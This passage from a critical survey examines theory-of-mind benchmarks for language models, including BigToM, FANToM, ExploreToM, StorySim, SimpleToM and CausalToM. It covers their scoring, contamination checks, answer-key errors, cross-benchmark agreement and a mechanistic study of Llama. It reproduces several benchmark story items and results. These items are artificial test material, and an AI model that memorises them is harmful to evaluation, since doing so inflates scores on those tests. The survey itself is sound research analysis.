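| First belief | She thinks it contains a pearl |
| Causal event | An octopus opens the oyster, which is empty, and swims off |
| Percept of the event | Mei notices this, or she does not |
| Action | She looks for another oyster, or she dives for this one |
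| Random event | A school of fish swims past |

A program then assembles test items from these sentences:

1. For a false-belief item, it takes everything down to the octopus, adds that Mei does not notice, and asks whether she thinks the oyster holds a pearl. She does.
2. For the true-belief control, it changes one sentence, so that Mei notices the octopus. She now thinks the oyster is empty.
3. For an action item, it keeps either story and asks what Mei will do.
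4. For a backward item, it leaves out whether she noticed, reports that she dived for the oyster, and asks what she believes.
5. For a further control, it replaces the octopus with the fish, which change nothing.

The action item takes two inferences, from what Mei sees to what she believes and from there to what she does:

P(action | percept, desire) = Σ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | percept)

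The sum runs over the beliefs she might have. The backward item reverses the second step:

P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief)

Here P(belief) depends on how likely Mei was to notice the octopus, which the reader has to guess. Each of the 200 completed templates yields 25 versions, for 5,000 items.

Gandhi and colleagues count a false-belief answer as correct only if the model also gets the true-belief version right. Otherwise, a model that ignored the octopus would get credit for saying that Mei expects a pearl. Some versions state her first belief, which can lead a model to repeat it. Many of the models did worse on these versions, which is consistent with copying the stated belief.

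With no worked example, GPT-4 got both the true-belief and false-belief versions of an item right at least 90% of the time when asked what a character believes, and 40% of the time on backward items. People also found backward items hard, getting 82% of the true-belief versions and 72% of the false-belief versions right, which would come to about 59% of pairs if their errors were independent. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about what the character had noticed, so the backward score partly reflects how ambiguous the items are.

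GPT-4 wrote the individual sentences in the stories used to test it, but a program chose which sentences to leave out. Gandhi and colleagues also had Claude 2 write a second set, and GPT-4 scored about the same on it, which suggests that writing its own test sentences gave it little advantage. All the stories follow one plan, which is a more serious limitation because a model that has learned the plan could use it on every story.

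### FANToM: linked questions about a conversation

Stories often include sentences that give the answer away, such as a remark that Carlos did not see the apple move. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) therefore used conversations, in which people seldom say what someone else doesn't know. An older OpenAI model wrote 256 of them, and paid annotators checked each one.

In the sample conversation, Kailey goes to get coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. Kailey then comes back. The benchmark asks six types of question about this:

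- what breed Kailey would think the dog is, in the model's own words
- the same question with two answers to choose from
- which characters could correctly answer a question about the breed
- which characters know that Linda has a golden retriever
- whether each character in turn could answer the question about the breed
- whether each character in turn knows about the golden retriever

The conversation mentions only one breed, and Kailey doesn't know it, so a model that repeats that breed gets the belief questions wrong. The wrong answers are designed to share more words with the conversation than the right ones do. For the strictest score, a model must correctly answer every type of question about the same piece of information.

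GPT-4, told to reason step by step, managed this for 26.6% of the sets in June 2023 and 14.8% in October, under the same version name. Llama-2 Chat, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, managed 0.4%. People managed 87.5%, but they were computer science students who answered only 32 sets and got 28 right. They also had fewer questions to get right, because Kim and colleagues left out the yes-or-no questions as redundant for people.

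All-or-nothing scoring, which Kosinski also used, penalizes occasional slips heavily, so the low total is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the pattern of errors. Models did much better at choosing what Kailey believes than at listing who knows the breed, although working out what Kailey believes requires knowing whether Kailey is on that list. A model that kept a record of what each person knew should not show this gap. Kim and colleagues call such partial success "illusory".

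They also trained a small model, Flan-T5 XL, on part of the benchmark and tested it on conversations about other topics. It matched people on individual question types but answered every question correctly in only 53.7% of the sets of linked questions. Linking the questions therefore gave some protection against shortcuts, even when a model had been trained on the format.

### ExploreToM: searching for stories that a model fails

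The benchmarks above fix their stories in advance, while ExploreToM, the program by Sclar and colleagues, searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It treats a story as a sequence of actions and tracks how each action changes the world and everyone's beliefs about it. If Beth salts an apple in front of Anne, the program records that Anne knows it is salted and that Beth knows Anne knows. It also allows for someone watching in secret, or being distracted by a phone without the others realising. The program derives the answer key from this record without using a language model.

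The program builds stories a few actions at a time and, after each addition, tests the model on what it has so far. It uses A*, a standard search method, which always extends the option with the lowest cost:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the share of questions about the partial story s that the model answers correctly. The second term, h(s), is larger if few random continuations would produce a story of the kind the user wants:

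h(s) = 0.1 × (1 − share of 50 continuations that qualify)

If the model gets 40% of the questions right and 30 of the 50 continuations qualify, the cost is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44. A partial story on which the model gets 20% right would have a lower cost, so the program would extend it first.

Sclar and colleagues report in their abstract accuracies as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. These figures measure the worst case. The search chose stories because the model did badly on them, and each figure is the model's lowest score across 18 combinations of actions, each tested with 90 stories. The highest scores were 77% for GPT-4o and 75% for Llama.

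Selection can produce low scores even if no story is harder than any other. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, and each story has five questions. Across 50 stories, there is a 95% chance that it will get two or fewer right on at least one, and a search would keep that story as a hard one. Sclar and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a random sample of questions from stories selected to be hard for it, this time including second-order questions, and it got 61% right. It got 68% on stories selected to be hard for Llama and 74% on those selected to be hard for Mixtral. The selected stories are therefore especially hard for the model used to select them, and a model's score on stories selected using another model is a better guide to how it would do on new ones.

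It is also doubtful that the failures are mainly about beliefs. Sclar and colleagues call a question "interesting" if the answer would be different for another character. GPT-4o got 58% of these right but 37% of the others, which required only knowing what had happened. Llama and Mixtral showed the same pattern. ExploreToM is good evidence that these models lost track of events in long sequences of actions, but it can't show that they would fail to track beliefs if they had followed the events.

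### StorySim: a separate wrong answer for each mistake

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, also generate stories by program, but they fix the important events in advance and do not select for difficulty. Their program, StorySim, starts from a "storyboard" that gives the characters, a map of the rooms, the number of events, and a few events that must happen at set times. It fills in the rest at random.

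Their basic story has 100 events, eight characters and six rooms. Bob and Alice meet in one room at step 10, and Bob sees Alice go to a second room. Later, while Bob is elsewhere, she moves to a third room and stays there. The question is where Bob thinks Alice is, and the correct answer is the second room. A model that ignores Bob's point of view would answer with the third room, and one that focuses on their meeting would answer with the first, so the type of error suggests how the model went wrong. The score is the share of questions answered correctly.

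Twelve students worked through 50 stories each and got 96% right on average. This suggests that the answer key is reliable, and it shows that people can follow these rather tedious stories.

In the basic story, however, the right answer is always the room that Alice was in before her last move. A model could therefore get every answer right without reading anything about Bob. There is no sign that any model did so, and the models' errors suggest that none did. Adding stories in which Bob sees the last move would rule out this shortcut, as true-belief controls do in other benchmarks.

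The results that Getachew and Saparov added in 2026 come mostly from second-order questions, such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. For comparison, they asked where Alice went when all three were in the same room, a question with the same answer but no mention of beliefs. All the models did better on this version. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4 were only 9 percentage points apart on the belief questions, despite the two years between them. On a wider set of four tasks, o3-mini did best on three and worst on the second-order one.

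Getachew and Saparov conclude that a model's ability to follow events sets an upper limit on its theory of mind, but their comparison does not quite establish this. The question about events identifies the moment when all three were together, while the belief question requires the model to find it. All the models except the Qwen models also sometimes answered a belief question correctly after failing the matching question about events, which would not happen if there were such a limit.

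In many of the errors, the model named no room. On second-order questions, GPT-4 often answered that there was not enough information, and the reasoning model R1 often ran out of tokens while reconstructing the story. When models did name a wrong room, they most often chose the one where the characters had first met. GPT-4 did this about equally often however long Alice waited before her last move, so it evidently wasn't just naming her latest location.

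### Contamination and how to look for it

Getachew and Saparov also used StorySim to recreate the Sally–Anne story with five events. GPT-4 and R1 both scored 100%. On random first-order stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%. The models may have done better on the Sally–Anne story because they had seen many versions of it in training, or because the random stories are harder to follow, since they were not written to make a point. People's scores on the same stories would help to separate these explanations.

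The usual check for contamination is to search the training data for runs of words from the test. "Sally puts the marble in the basket" has seven words, so it contains three five-word runs. If one appears in the training data, the item may have leaked. Getachew and Saparov searched C4, a large collection of web pages often used in training, and found no five-word run from their stories.

This method finds copied text but not the same story in different words. Changing "marble" to "coin" changes all three runs, because each contains that word, but the plot stays the same. A search of C4 also leaves out everything else a model was trained on, and developers of closed models don't usually publish a list of their training data. It's a little surprising that the search found no matches even for the reworded StorySim stories, since many five-word phrases are common in English. Unusual room names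 might explain it.

Sclar and colleagues inadvertently showed how much such a search can miss. They trained a small Llama model on about 80,000 questions and answers from ExploreToM, using stories they had generated themselves, and its score on ToMi rose from 68% to 95%. The model did not need copies of the ToMi items to improve, so someone who searched its training data for ToMi stories might well find nothing and conclude that the training data had not inflated the score.

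| Benchmark | Before training | After training on ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM, with longer chains of belief | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| FANToM, all linked questions | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The gains were largest on benchmarks made of similar generated stories. Sclar and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on FANToM to its long conversations, since they had trained the model on much shorter texts. The model may instead have learned to solve only one kind of puzzle. Either way, its ToMi score would greatly overstate how well it tracks beliefs in a conversation.

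Release dates are sometimes a better check. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on nine benchmarks. It got 82% on ToMATO, published in 2025, and 78% on CogToM, published in 2026. If OpenAI has not changed that version, its training data cannot include those items, though it may include the psychology experiments that inspired them. Dates don't help with ToMi, which came out four years before the model, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out exposure to public benchmarks.

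### Wrong answer keys

A model that tracks beliefs perfectly will still lose marks if the answer key is wrong. If 3% of the key's answers were wrong, the model would score 97% on single questions, but only 83% if questions were grouped into sets of six independent questions and a set counted only when all six were marked right. Searching for stories that a model fails is also likely to turn up errors in the key, because a correct answer marked against a wrong key looks like a failure.

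The builders of these benchmarks have done some checking:

- For FANToM, Kim and colleagues removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets that annotators had marked as erroneous.
- In ExploreToM, a human reader agreed with 99 of 100 answers about the plain stories. After a language model had rewritten them in more natural prose, agreement was 89%, so Sclar and colleagues use only the plain versions for testing.
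- For BigToM, Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the stories contain errors of common sense.

Chung and colleagues later dropped 50 BigToM items because the story left out the event that the answer depended on. Mei's story would have the same problem if it ended before the octopus arrived but the answer key still listed her as believing that the oyster was empty. All 50 items are of the same type, which suggests a fault in how the program assembled the sentences. Rating the sentences themselves would not reveal this fault.

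One of the examples Gandhi and colleagues print is also doubtful. The wind blows a parcel containing a book off Azola's doorstep, and a neighbour leaves another parcel there, containing a scarf. Azola then retrieves the original parcel. According to the answer key, she believes "the package" contains a scarf. That makes sense if the question is about the parcel on the doorstep, but a careful reader could answer that she believes it contains a book, since she has just picked up the parcel with the book in it.

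Chung and colleagues had three people answer 249 questions from the nine benchmarks. At least two of them agreed on a single answer to 219 questions, and all 219 answers matched the key. This is weaker evidence that the key is correct than it seems, because the sample contains only questions that one of the tested models had already answered in line with the key, and those are the least likely to have a wrong key. Even in this sample, 30 questions (12%) had no majority answer. An audit of a random sample would be more informative.

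### Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

If several benchmarks all measured belief tracking, they should rank models in much the same order. *Jev-ToM* makes it possible to check this, because Chung and colleagues gave the same 11,117 questions to 12 models. Seven of the models generate text, and the other five are typed decision models, which choose from a list of options and give a probability for each. Jev, the typed decision model that the study is named after, came first overall with 73.2%, just ahead of GPT-3.5 with 71.6%. None of the 12 was among the strongest models available when the study appeared in October 2026.

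The table shows rank correlations between benchmarks, calculated from the scores of the 12 models. A value of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmarks compared | All questions | Belief questions only |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM and FANToM | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| FANToM and ToMi | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| BigToM and ToMi | 0.79 | 0.15 |

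The benchmarks agree fairly well until we remove the control questions, which suggests that much of the agreement comes from general reading ability. These correlations are rough because they are based on only 12 models and, for ToMi, 96 belief questions. But the differences between models on ToMi are too large to be chance. GPT-3.5 got 83% of ToMi's belief questions right, while SmolLM3, a small open-weight model, got 20%. Guessing between the two options would give 50%. SmolLM3 also got 80% of ToMi's control questions right. A model that usually named the object's real location would score low on the belief questions and high on the control questions in this way.

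Some disagreement between the benchmarks is legitimate because they do not all test the same thing. Most SimpleToM questions are about what a character will do or whether the character's behaviour was reasonable, not what the character knows. SimpleToM's ranking of the models barely correlates with BigToM's (0.03). The model Valen ranked first on SimpleToM and tenth on BigToM.

This makes an average over benchmarks hard to interpret. When Chung and colleagues left out the control questions, GPT-3.5 overtook Jev by 70.9% to 69.1%. They weighted the benchmarks equally, and ToMi contributed heavily to the reversal because Jev got only 50% of ToMi's belief questions right. Without ToMi, Jev would still have led by about 2 points, so the order of the top two models depended on 96 questions out of more than 10,000.

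## Do a model's answers follow one consistent account of how beliefs cause actions?

Most of the benchmarks above score each answer against a key. Another kind of test checks whether a language model's answers are consistent with each other. It assumes that anyone with a theory of mind has a causal model of how beliefs and desires together produce actions. They can use it to predict actions from beliefs and desires, and to infer beliefs from actions, as the questions in BigToM require. Because these predictions and inferences come from the same causal model, they should be consistent even if that model is wrong.

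### A small inconsistency

Jason wants a piece of fruit. He likes apples and dislikes oranges. There is a closed box beside him and a covered basket fifty steps away. Suppose a researcher asks a model three questions, each in a new conversation:

1. Jason thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples. Where will he go? The model answers "the basket".
2. Jason went to the basket. What did he believe? The model answers that he thought the box held apples and the basket held oranges.
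3. Jason thinks the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges. Where will he go? The model answers "the box".

The belief in the second answer cannot explain why Jason went to the basket, because in the third answer the model predicts that this belief would lead him to the box. The model could have inferred a different belief and still been consistent. For example, if it had answered that Jason thought the box held oranges and the basket held both fruits, that would also explain why he went to the basket. A model's answers can also be consistent but quite unlike a person's. If they treated people as seeking out fruit they dislike, its predictions and inferences would agree with each other even though both were wrong.

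The same check works with probabilities. Suppose the model gives "basket" a probability of 0.9 if Jason thinks the oranges are in the box, and 0.1 if he thinks the apples are. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand, then once he has gone to the basket,

P(he thinks the oranges are in the box) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If the model gives 0.3 when asked directly, either it is not using its own predictions to interpret the action, or it did not initially assign the two beliefs equal probability.

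### GPT-4o on fruit and films

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) takes the word "theory" literally and looks for three features: predictions should follow systematically from beliefs, desires and costs (coherence), the same principles should carry over to new situations (abstractness), and predictions of actions should match inferences about mental states (consistency). Abstractness and consistency do not require a model to reason as people do.

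In Muchovej and colleagues' first task, the one about Jason's fruit, each container can hold apples, oranges or both. Jason can believe any of these about each container, and he likes apples, oranges or both. The researchers gave all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and real contents to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and compared its predictions with those of simple programs. One program mimics human reasoning by weighing beliefs, desires and the effort of walking, and the others ignore some of these.

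The second task replaces the containers with two films at a foreign festival, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. Every fruit story has a matching film story, with the sooner film in place of the nearer box. An earlier draft by Muchovej and colleagues gives the rates of agreement:

| What the program considers | Agreement with GPT-4o, fruit | Agreement with GPT-4o, films |
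|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and cost | 87% | 60% |
| Desires and cost | 66% | 49% |
| Cost only | 74% | 45% |

GPT-4o did better than a model that always chose the box, although such a model would agree with the human-like program nearly as often (85% of the time, compared with GPT-4o's 87%). The cost-only program always chooses the box, so GPT-4o must have chosen the box in the 180 cases where the two agree and the basket in the other 63. To reach 87% agreement with the human-like program, it must have chosen the basket in 34 of the 36 cases where that program does. Those 36 cases include every combination of real contents, so GPT-4o was going by what Jason believed and not by where the fruit was.

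The same calculation for the films shows that GPT-4o chose the later film in all 36 cases where the human-like program chooses it, but also in 97 of the other 207. So whenever it erred, it made the character wait when the sooner film would do.

Some of these may not be mistakes, because the two tasks are not quite equivalent. Jason can take an apple from a box that holds both fruits and leave the oranges, but someone who dislikes action films cannot watch only the romantic half of a mixed one, so it would be reasonable for them to wait 90 minutes for a pure romance. Someone who likes both genres might also wait for a film that has both. These cases could account for at most 36 of the 97.

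The wording of the questions may have contributed too. In the prompts from a short version of the study, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the fruit question asks which container John "would" take fruit from, while the film question asks which screening Alex "should" go to. Asking what someone would do is different from asking what they should do, as Bloom and German noted about children.

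Muchovej and colleagues also measured how well GPT-4o's answers about fruit predicted its answers about films. The correlation was fairly high for inferred beliefs (0.78), lower for actions (0.48) and very low for inferred desires (0.18).

### Did its predictions match its inferences?

The stricter consistency test uses the probabilities, as in the example above. For fruit, GPT-4o's direct inferences did not correlate positively with those calculated from its own predictions. For films, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs. However, the formulas in the short version treat every belief as equally likely beforehand. The prompts include what the containers really hold, and a sensible reader might assume that people are usually right about such things. This difference could explain some of the mismatch on beliefs.

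The three-question check is the more lenient test. It counts an inference as valid if GPT-4o, given the inferred belief or desire, predicts the action that the inference was meant to explain.

| What GPT-4o inferred | Valid, fruit | Valid, films |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 78% | 81% |
| Desire | 58% | 83% |
| Belief and desire together | 56% | 89% |

Random inferences would score about 50%, since each story comes in two versions, one for each action. The film scores are far above that, but two of the fruit scores are barely above it, although the 56% is based on only 18 stories. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions are "unrelated" to its inferences. That is too strong for the films, where the 2025 version describes the agreement as "striking". Oddly, GPT-4o was more consistent on the task where it reasoned less like a person.

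The evidence is limited to one model from 2024, GPT-4o, which had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. Muchovej and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model but expect others to do similarly. Results for later models do not appear to have been published. The stricter test needs token probabilities, which not every provider supplies, but the three-question check needs only the model's answers, so it could be run on any current model.

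People are inconsistent too, but no human participants took these consistency tests. Muchovej and colleagues expect anything with a theory of mind to score near 100%. But people made many mistakes when inferring beliefs from actions in BigToM, so they might well score lower on these tests. A score of 89% on the film test would be ordinary if people scored 90%, though people seem less likely to score as low as 56% on the fruit test.

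The inconsistency that Muchovej and colleagues found may also come from a weakness that isn't specific to reasoning about minds. Wolfram and Schein found in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* that GPT-4o often gave inconsistent answers to very different prompts that relied on the same information. Such a weakness would still count against the claim that GPT-4o answers questions about beliefs from a single causal model.

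### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model that correctly identifies a person's belief also uses it to predict and judge what that person does. In one of its 1,147 stories, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy, and the story does not mention what she sees or thinks. The model must say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

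| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The models usually answered correctly that Mary did not know about the mould, but then often predicted and judged her behaviour as if she did. When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, its score rose to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and 84.1% on judging it. Asking it to think step by step helped much less. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that her neighbour would keep away "upon knowing or suspecting" that it was there, although the neighbour had no reason to suspect anything.

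The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because SimpleToM has no true-belief controls. The main character is always unaware, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. The very small Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8%, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%, which suggests that some high scores reflect a tendency to answer "no". That tendency would exaggerate the gap between stating a belief and using it, but it would not explain why GPT-4o scored 15% on judgment, far below chance. GPT-4o may have judged Mary by what the reader knows, or taken "reasonable" to mean that buying the chips was a good idea.

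The size of the gap also depends on the method. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave the same questions to three open-weight models and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour, a gap of about 70 points. Gu and colleagues had found a gap of about 50 points for the same model, with scores of 88.1% and 38.5%.

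Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its score on behaviour questions to 63.2%. Giving it answered examples raised that score to 66.0% but lowered its score on judgment questions from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the examples had taught Llama to take into account what the character knows, both scores should have risen. Llama may instead have learned which kind of answer to choose for behaviour questions.

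### Predicting a move and responding to it

A model that predicts behaviour correctly might still not act on its prediction. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call predicting others "literal" theory of mind and adapting to them "functional" theory of mind. They argue that most benchmarks measure only the literal kind. We can't assume that a language model will take into account what it knows an opponent will do, as we can with a person.

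Their simplest test is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure regret, which is how far a player falls short of the best possible score:

regret per round = (best possible total − actual total) / 100

A player who chooses at random has an expected regret of 1 per round, and a player who always wins has a regret of 0.

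| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama-2 could predict that the opponent would play Rock again but still played little better than at random. The reasoning model played almost perfectly, even though it often mispredicted the opponent's move. It did much worse, with a regret of 0.91, against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's.

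These results support the claim that a model can predict another agent's actions without using the prediction, but they are less clear evidence about how models answer questions. Mixtral's 96.7% came from continuing a record of the game. When Riemer and colleagues asked it for the prediction directly, it was right only 59.6% of the time. Acting on those predictions would have given it a regret of 0.61, and its actual regret with question prompts was 0.88, a much smaller gap than when it continued the record.

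It is also unclear whether the missing ability has much to do with minds. Llama-3 70B had a regret of 0.24 even when the prompt gave the opponent's next move, so it failed either to work out what beats Rock or to apply that over a long game. The simple learning program did well on both measures without representing anybody's beliefs. Riemer and colleagues accept that functional theory of mind does not require an explicit model of a mind, so success on their test is not evidence of one.

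*EnactToM* (2026) applies the distinction to agents that share a simulated household, with private information and limited communication. Seven frontier models failed its hard tasks. But the benchmark adds harder tasks as models improve, so poor scores on them partly reflect its design.

### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game in which the right move depends on what someone believes. The model plays with a teammate, B, against C and D. Objects go in and out of containers while players enter and leave the room. The model then learns which player must name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can ask someone about a container or tell someone what is in it, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass without a penalty.

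Suppose B sees a ball go into the box and leaves, and C then replaces the ball with a banana. If B will have to say what is in the box, the model should tell B about the banana. If nothing has changed since B left, the model should pass. Other scenarios test whether the model treats opponents differently from its teammate, and whether it asks for help when it has itself been out of the room.

Ackerman ran 26 scenarios 10 times each on 28 models released since May 2024, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Ten people recruited from AI alignment groups did well on every task. Without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. Some newer models matched people at judging what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising that their own knowledge might be out of date. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on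 every task.

To find out where the failures came from, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The table shows the average scores of the more capable models that were still available, tested without reasoning.

| What the model has to recognise | Story | List |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Whether B knows or has a false belief | 89.3% | 98.1% |
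| Whether B's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Whether the other player is a teammate or an opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% |

The capable models could mostly choose the right action once they had this information. (The list did not help most of the seven weakest models, so their failures may have come from choosing actions badly and not from losing track of beliefs.)

The difference between the second and third rows suggests that a model may be using a shortcut. In the second task, B is in the room at the end if B knows the contents and outside if B is wrong. In the third, B is always outside. A model that told B the answer whenever B was outside would score 100% on the second task and 50% on the third. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.3% and 60.0%. GPT-5.2 scored 98.3% on both, so it was evidently not relying on this rule. Ackerman also found that successful models scored lower when more changes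 in players' beliefs were added, but about the same when irrelevant events were added, as one would expect if the models were tracking beliefs.

Claude Opus 4.6 and most of the other capable models could always name B's false belief when asked. The question covered only stories in which B was wrong, so these answers do not show that the models knew what B believed and failed to use it. Many of their mistakes came in stories where B was right and they gave up half a point to say so. A habit of volunteering information could also explain those mistakes.

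The self-knowledge result has a problem with its scoring. Suppose the model sees an apple go into the box, leaves the room while others stay, and must later name what is in the box. Ackerman counts asking B as correct. Asking guarantees one point but deducts half a point, so the model gains 0.5. If it passes instead, its expected gain is p, the probability that the apple is still there. Passing is better whenever p is above 0.5, and nothing in the story suggests that anyone moved the apple.

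Ackerman also asked the models directly whether they knew for certain what the container held. The answer to this question does not depend on points, yet the capable models still averaged only 61.5%, compared with 95.0% when asked the same question about B. The deficit therefore looks real, at least for models answering without reasoning.

### Decrypto

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a board game in which players have to consider what two others know. Alice and Bob share four numbered secret words, such as "star, jazz, thunder, plane". Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code and gives a hint for each digit. Bob and Eve, who doesn't know the words, both try to guess the code. Eve can use hints from earlier turns, so Alice's hints must be clear to Bob without giving the words away. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses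 wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and win if they last eight turns.

Pairs of people won four of ten games against a model playing Eve. Lupu and colleagues then replayed these games with models in Bob's place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning won 17%, and the other language models won between 0% and 7%, but the samples are small. Bob also has to share Alice's associations between words, so a model could lose without misjudging what anyone knows. Two simple word-association programs played well with each other but won no games with the human hints.

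A further experiment tests this more directly. Alice gives her hints and then has to predict Eve's guess. All the models except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that Eve would find the code on nearly every turn, although she found it about half the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Like the youngest children in the Maxi study, the models answered as if someone else had the same information they had. Telling them that Eve did not know the words made no difference.

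Lupu and colleagues also adapted the Smarties test. They asked Eve to guess the secret words, then separately revealed the words and asked what she would have guessed beforehand. Most models correctly gave an answer that differed from the real words. But no model reproduced its original guess more than 10% of the time, though this is a demanding standard because all four words have to match. Lupu and colleagues do not report how people would do, and people would have the advantage of remembering their first guess.

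The machine-learning conference ICML accepted the study in 2026. The conference abstract still reports that "state-of-the-art reasoning models" did worse than older ones on these experiments, but the reasoning models named in the 2025 paper include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were no longer state of the art by 2026.

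## How does a model work out what a character believes?

The tests described so far all rely on models' answers, and different computations can lead to the same answer. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the numbers the network computes before it answers, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). They report that the model numbers the characters, containers and contents of a story in order of appearance, and finds the answer by matching these numbers. The study appeared as a preprint in May 2025 and at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

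### Moving information between words

Llama-3-70B has 80 layers. At every token it keeps a list of 8,192 numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it:

new list = old list + contribution from attention + contribution from a feed-forward step

The feed-forward step uses only the token's own list, so information can move between tokens only through attention. Because each layer adds to the list, a late layer can use information that a much earlier layer put there.

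Attention works by matching. From each token's list, the model computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current token with the key at each earlier token by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The better the match, the more weight the earlier token gets:

weight ∝ exp(query · key / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists. Suppose the query is (0, 2) and two earlier tokens have the keys (2, 0) and (0, 2). The products add up to 0 for the first token and 4 for the second. Without the division by √d, the weights are in the ratio e⁰ to e⁴, or 1 to 54.6, so the second token, whose key matches the query, gets 98% of the weight. The model then adds mostly that token's value to the current token's list.

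Prakash and colleagues propose that Llama uses this matching to fetch information it stored earlier, in a pattern they call a lookback. An earlier token holds the information, called the payload, along with an address that identifies it. A later token holds a pointer with the same identifying information, and matching the pointer to the address retrieves the payload. It makes sense that a language model would learn to do this, because it processes the story before the question that determines which fact is needed.

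To test the proposal, Prakash and colleagues used interchange interventions, which replace part of a model's activity on one story with its activity on another. They ran Llama on an original story and on a paired story that differed in a planned way, and saved the activity from both. Then they ran the original again, inserted activity from the paired story at chosen tokens and layers, and let the remaining layers run. If the answer changes, the inserted activity must carry something the answer depends on.

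In one test, David fills a bottle with beer, and Llama is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. It answers "unknown", since Bob isn't in the story. In a paired story, Bob fills the bottle, and copying the model's internal activity at his name from that story into the first changes the answer to "beer". Prakash and colleagues repeated such swaps for every token and layer. They found that information about the character and the container reached the end of the prompt first, and that information about the drink replaced it in later layers. These swaps show which tokens and layers the information passes through, but not what the activity at each step encodes.

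### The CausalToM stories

The method needs pairs of stories that differ in one respect, and the model must reliably answer questions about both. Most theory-of-mind benchmarks are too hard for the models or have no such pairs. Only BigToM met both conditions, but changing one element of a BigToM story can make the rest incoherent. In one story about a flood, a gate opens and releases the water, and the later sentences make no sense if the gate stays closed.

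Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote a simpler dataset, CausalToM. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Some versions also state whether each character can observe the other's actions. The stories draw on 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents, each of which can be changed independently. Llama's prompt also includes the rules that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe, and that the answer is "unknown" if a character has no belief about the container.

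| Question | Neither observes the other | Bob observes Carla |
|---|---|---|
| What does Bob believe the bottle contains? | beer | beer |
| What does Bob believe the cup contains? | unknown | coffee |
| What does Carla believe the cup contains? | coffee | coffee |
| What does Carla believe the bottle contains? | unknown | unknown |

Llama got 95.7% of these questions right when the story did not mention who could observe whom, and 99% when it did.

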